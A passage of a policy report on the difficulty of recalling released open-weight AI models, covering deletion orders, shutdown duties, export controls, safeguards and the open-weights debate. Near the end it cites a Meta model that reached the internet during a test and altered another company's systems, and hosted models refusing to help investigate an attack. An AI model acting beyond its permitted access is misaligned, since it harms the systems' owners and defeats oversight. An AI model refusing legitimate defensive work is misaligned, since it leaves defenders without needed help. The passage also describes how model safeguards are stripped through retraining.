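The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without clear permission, and a 2021 settlement required it to delete the resulting models and algorithms. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' consent. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete its face recognition images and anything developed from them, and tell other companies that held the images to do the same.

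The FTC uses these orders to take away what a company gained by misusing data. They work because the company, or a few suppliers it can name, holds every copy. If the FTC had issued one against Runway over the abuse images linked to Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, Runway would have had to do roughly what it later did voluntarily. People who had already downloaded the model would not have been parties to the order.

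California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at dangerous AI models, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". An early draft seemed to extend this duty to every copy of a model. Open-weight developers objected that they could not comply, so the bill's sponsor narrowed the duty to copies and modified versions under the developer's control.

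The change was reasonable, since a duty nobody can meet amounts to a ban on publishing weights. But it let a developer publish a model and still meet the shutdown duty by switching off its own servers. The bill's requirement to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm would have done more about open weights, because it applied before release. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that American lawmakers have since proposed that developers build in a "kill switch" to suspend their models. A kill switch would have the same limit once people had downloaded the weights.

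A U.S. order against people who share weights might also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include speech protections.

### Substitutes for recall

If a developer can't get copies back, governments and companies can still make them harder to obtain, harder to run or less dangerous. The table lists five ways of doing this.

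| Measure | Effect on the three lags | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by hosting sites | Shortens the remedy lag for casual users | Copies already downloaded, file-sharing networks and sites abroad |
| Limits on cloud services | Shortens the remedy lag for large models | Copies on people's own machines and in foreign data centres |
| Export controls on chips | Slows the spread of large-scale use | Small users and those in countries without restrictions |
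| Safeguards built in before release | None, but makes each copy less dangerous | Copies that someone has retrained |
| Protection of likely targets | Shortens the remedy lag whoever holds a copy | Targets that cannot be protected, or whose owners do nothing |

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments could ban an open-weight model that had failed a safety review. People would normally download such a model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. A ban would push the model into the underground markets that sell stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies do not use. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng making the usual objection that weights spread around the world in minutes, so only law-abiding users would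 lose them. MacCarthy answers that gun control has saved lives despite facing the same objection.

Most people take the most convenient copy. When Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, users moved to a mirror on the same site, and far fewer would have found it if Hugging Face had refused to host it. But a few people with a file-sharing program can keep a small model available, so removal reduces the number of casual users more than the number of determined ones. That helps with sexualised images, where thousands of people each do some harm, but much less with a planned attack, which needs only one user.

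Modified versions make removal harder. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. If Alibaba recalled one of them, Hugging Face would have to decide what to do with every model derived from it, some of which might not have the fault. Licences are no substitute for removal. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited military use.

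A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes if it knows which model the customer is running. That is easy to find out when the customer advertises the model by name, but much harder when the customer rents bare servers and loads its own files, because even slight retraining defeats a check for exact copies. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down the servers those customers used. Someone running a small stripped model would have needed well below that amount of computing power.

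Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. The weights themselves are a poor chokepoint because American export rules exempt published weights, as the forum post *The Open Weight Paradox* notes. The order that stopped Claude Fable 5 worked because Anthropic had not published the weights.

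Chips are easier to control than weights because people can't copy them. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule on renting out advanced chips, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes. A supplier needs a licence to send such chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of computing power, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip scores 15,824, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

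That limit is low for a company that wants to train a leading model but very high for somebody who only wants to run one. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b, for example, to run on a single H100. The rule also applies regardless of which model a customer runs, so it could not enforce a recall. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The department used to say that its export rules did not cover cloud computing, and it had supported a bill to give it this power, which Congress has not passed.

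China could control the release of its own companies' models before anyone had copied the weights. Uren (2026) reported in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. After a formal proposal, Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was showing it could stop the supply but was not doing so.

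Controls on hosted models can also increase the appeal of models that nobody can recall. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the Fable order and advertised it as free of borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so the order can at most have helped to sell it. At a summit that month, President Macron warned that a United States able to "turn off the switch" overnight would also harm American AI companies.

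Safeguards added before release are the only measures in the table that come with every copy, including copies nobody can find. Most are weak, and many models on Hugging Face have had theirs removed.

A more durable method is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues review the results so far. Several teams have greatly reduced what models know about subjects relevant to biological weapons. One of them used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but its filter also removed many harmless documents. Another team found filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. The method seems to work best for whole scientific fields, and poorly for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests. It may suit hacking least, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

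Casper and colleagues conclude that someone with enough data and computing power can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make that expensive. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which harmless retraining had this effect, and standard tests often missed the change.

Developers can also release a model in stages, offering it on their own servers first, watching what people do with it, and publishing the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Part of the detection lag then passes while the developer can still withhold the weights. NTIA notes that useful research during such a stage can take weeks, months or sometimes years, and few companies would want to wait that long in a competitive market.

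Protecting the targets can limit harm from copied models. A patch works against every copy of a hacking tool, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests whatever model the customer used. But a patch helps only if owners install it, and many had not installed Microsoft's when WannaCry struck. Some targets have no such protection, such as a woman whose online photograph can be put into an image generator.

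### Hosted models as an early warning

The most capable models are usually hosted, and open-weight models reach the same level some time later. Misuse that developers find in their own logs can therefore serve as a warning to governments and other developers of what equally capable open-weight models might soon help people do. For example, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards.

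How useful the warning is depends on how far behind open-weight models are. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task, and at about four months in May 2026. According to National Law Review, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May 2026. In July it judged GLM-5.2 about equal to an American model released six months earlier. These estimates rest on different tests, so the differences between them may mean little, but the 2026 estimates all fall between four and eight months.

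Few drugs would have been withdrawn in that time. Of the drugs in the Oxford study that were launched after 1950, 38% left the market within a year of the first reported death. European regulators' formal safety reviews took a median of almost seven months, longer than Epoch's gap. Correction that fast has mostly happened when the harm appeared quickly and was unusual. The 45 days in the Janssen vaccine case would have left about two and a half months of a four-month gap.

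Someone still has to use the remaining time to protect the likely targets. Suppose a developer notices a new kind of misuse two months after releasing a hosted model, and governments and companies take another month to agree on a response. With a four-month gap, they would have one month left, about half the time Windows users had to patch their systems before WannaCry.

The comparison with drugs is rough, and in some ways too pessimistic. The drug figures measure the delay from a death, while a developer searching its logs may find attempted misuse before anyone is hurt. Developers may also find dangers when they test their models before release. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos 5 to repair flaws before similar models became widely available.

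In other ways it is too optimistic. A criminal who knows that Anthropic searches its logs can wait for an open-weight model, whereas a drug's users have no unmonitored version to choose. The gap is also an average over many tasks, and on some of them there may be no gap. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, topped a major coding leaderboard ahead of Fable 5 in July 2026, according to National Law Review, so hosted models might have given no warning of harm from that kind of skill. The two models may also fail in different ways, as different drugs do. The lists of withdrawn drugs leave out those that regulators never acted on, so the 38% overstates how fast harm is corrected.

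A warning helps little unless someone has the authority to act on it. The European Commission could restrict a new open-weight model before many people had it. The United States began a voluntary government review of leading models in 2026, but Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that it exempts American companies' open-weight models. MacCarthy believes the exemption also covers Chinese ones. The government has not published the rules, so neither account is certain.

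### The dispute over open weights

Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, are most concerned that open weights have "no undo button". They worry that developers and governments may not learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold until people have downloaded it. They also point out that no common standard exists, so one company can publish what another considers too dangerous to release. They propose a tiered system rather than a ban. A developer would publish the weights of a highly capable model only after showing that the risks are manageable, and would share riskier models with fewer people.

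More than 200 companies and organisations disagreed in an open letter of July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which asks governments to avoid "premature restrictions". They concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable strength that they can run and adapt. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

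The signatories have commercial interests. Hugging Face, Ollama and Featherless distribute open-weight models, including copies of WizardLM-2, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. But Google and OpenAI also signed, although they earn money from hosted models. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to hosted models and would gain from limits on free competitors.

The argument about defence is strongest for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can repair it for everyone. Hugging Face needed open-weight models to investigate the attack on its systems, because hosted ones refused to help. Companies could loosen the restrictions on hosted models for verified defenders, and some already do. But Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, says academics who study attacks have a much harder time getting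 such access. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, since a defender may need months to produce a vaccine even with an excellent model.

Openness can also shorten some of the three lags and lengthen others. Outsiders who can examine a model may find its faults sooner, and Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a near-frontier system. But outsiders can't repair other people's copies, and someone who uses a model to plan an attack prefers an unrepaired copy.

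In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond each of hosted models, other technology such as search engines, and the open-weight models already available. Under this test, only marginal risk would justify special restrictions. Based on the evidence available then, NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them.

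This test prevents pointless rules. Banning a model that is no better than those people have already downloaded would protect nobody, and the same reasoning counts against Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM-2. But the third comparison has a weakness when developers release models often. If each new model is 10% more dangerous than the last, each might pass as a small addition, yet after ten releases the danger would be 2.6 times as great. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline. NTIA recognized part of this problem when it said that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

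NTIA also acknowledged that most evidence about a model's risks comes from models that are already public. Evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might therefore arrive only after release. The letter's signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That works for hosted models, because the developer can act as soon as a harm is demonstrated. With open weights, waiting for a demonstrated harm means accepting that the copies that caused it will stay in use.

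The case for checks before release is therefore stronger for open weights than for hosted models, though it applies only to models much more capable than those people can already download. American policy in 2026 appears to do the reverse. MacCarthy cites Muse Spark 1.1, a hosted Meta model that reached the internet during a test because of an outside contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. In August Meta was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. If the exemption is as broad as he believes, Meta could publish them without independent review.
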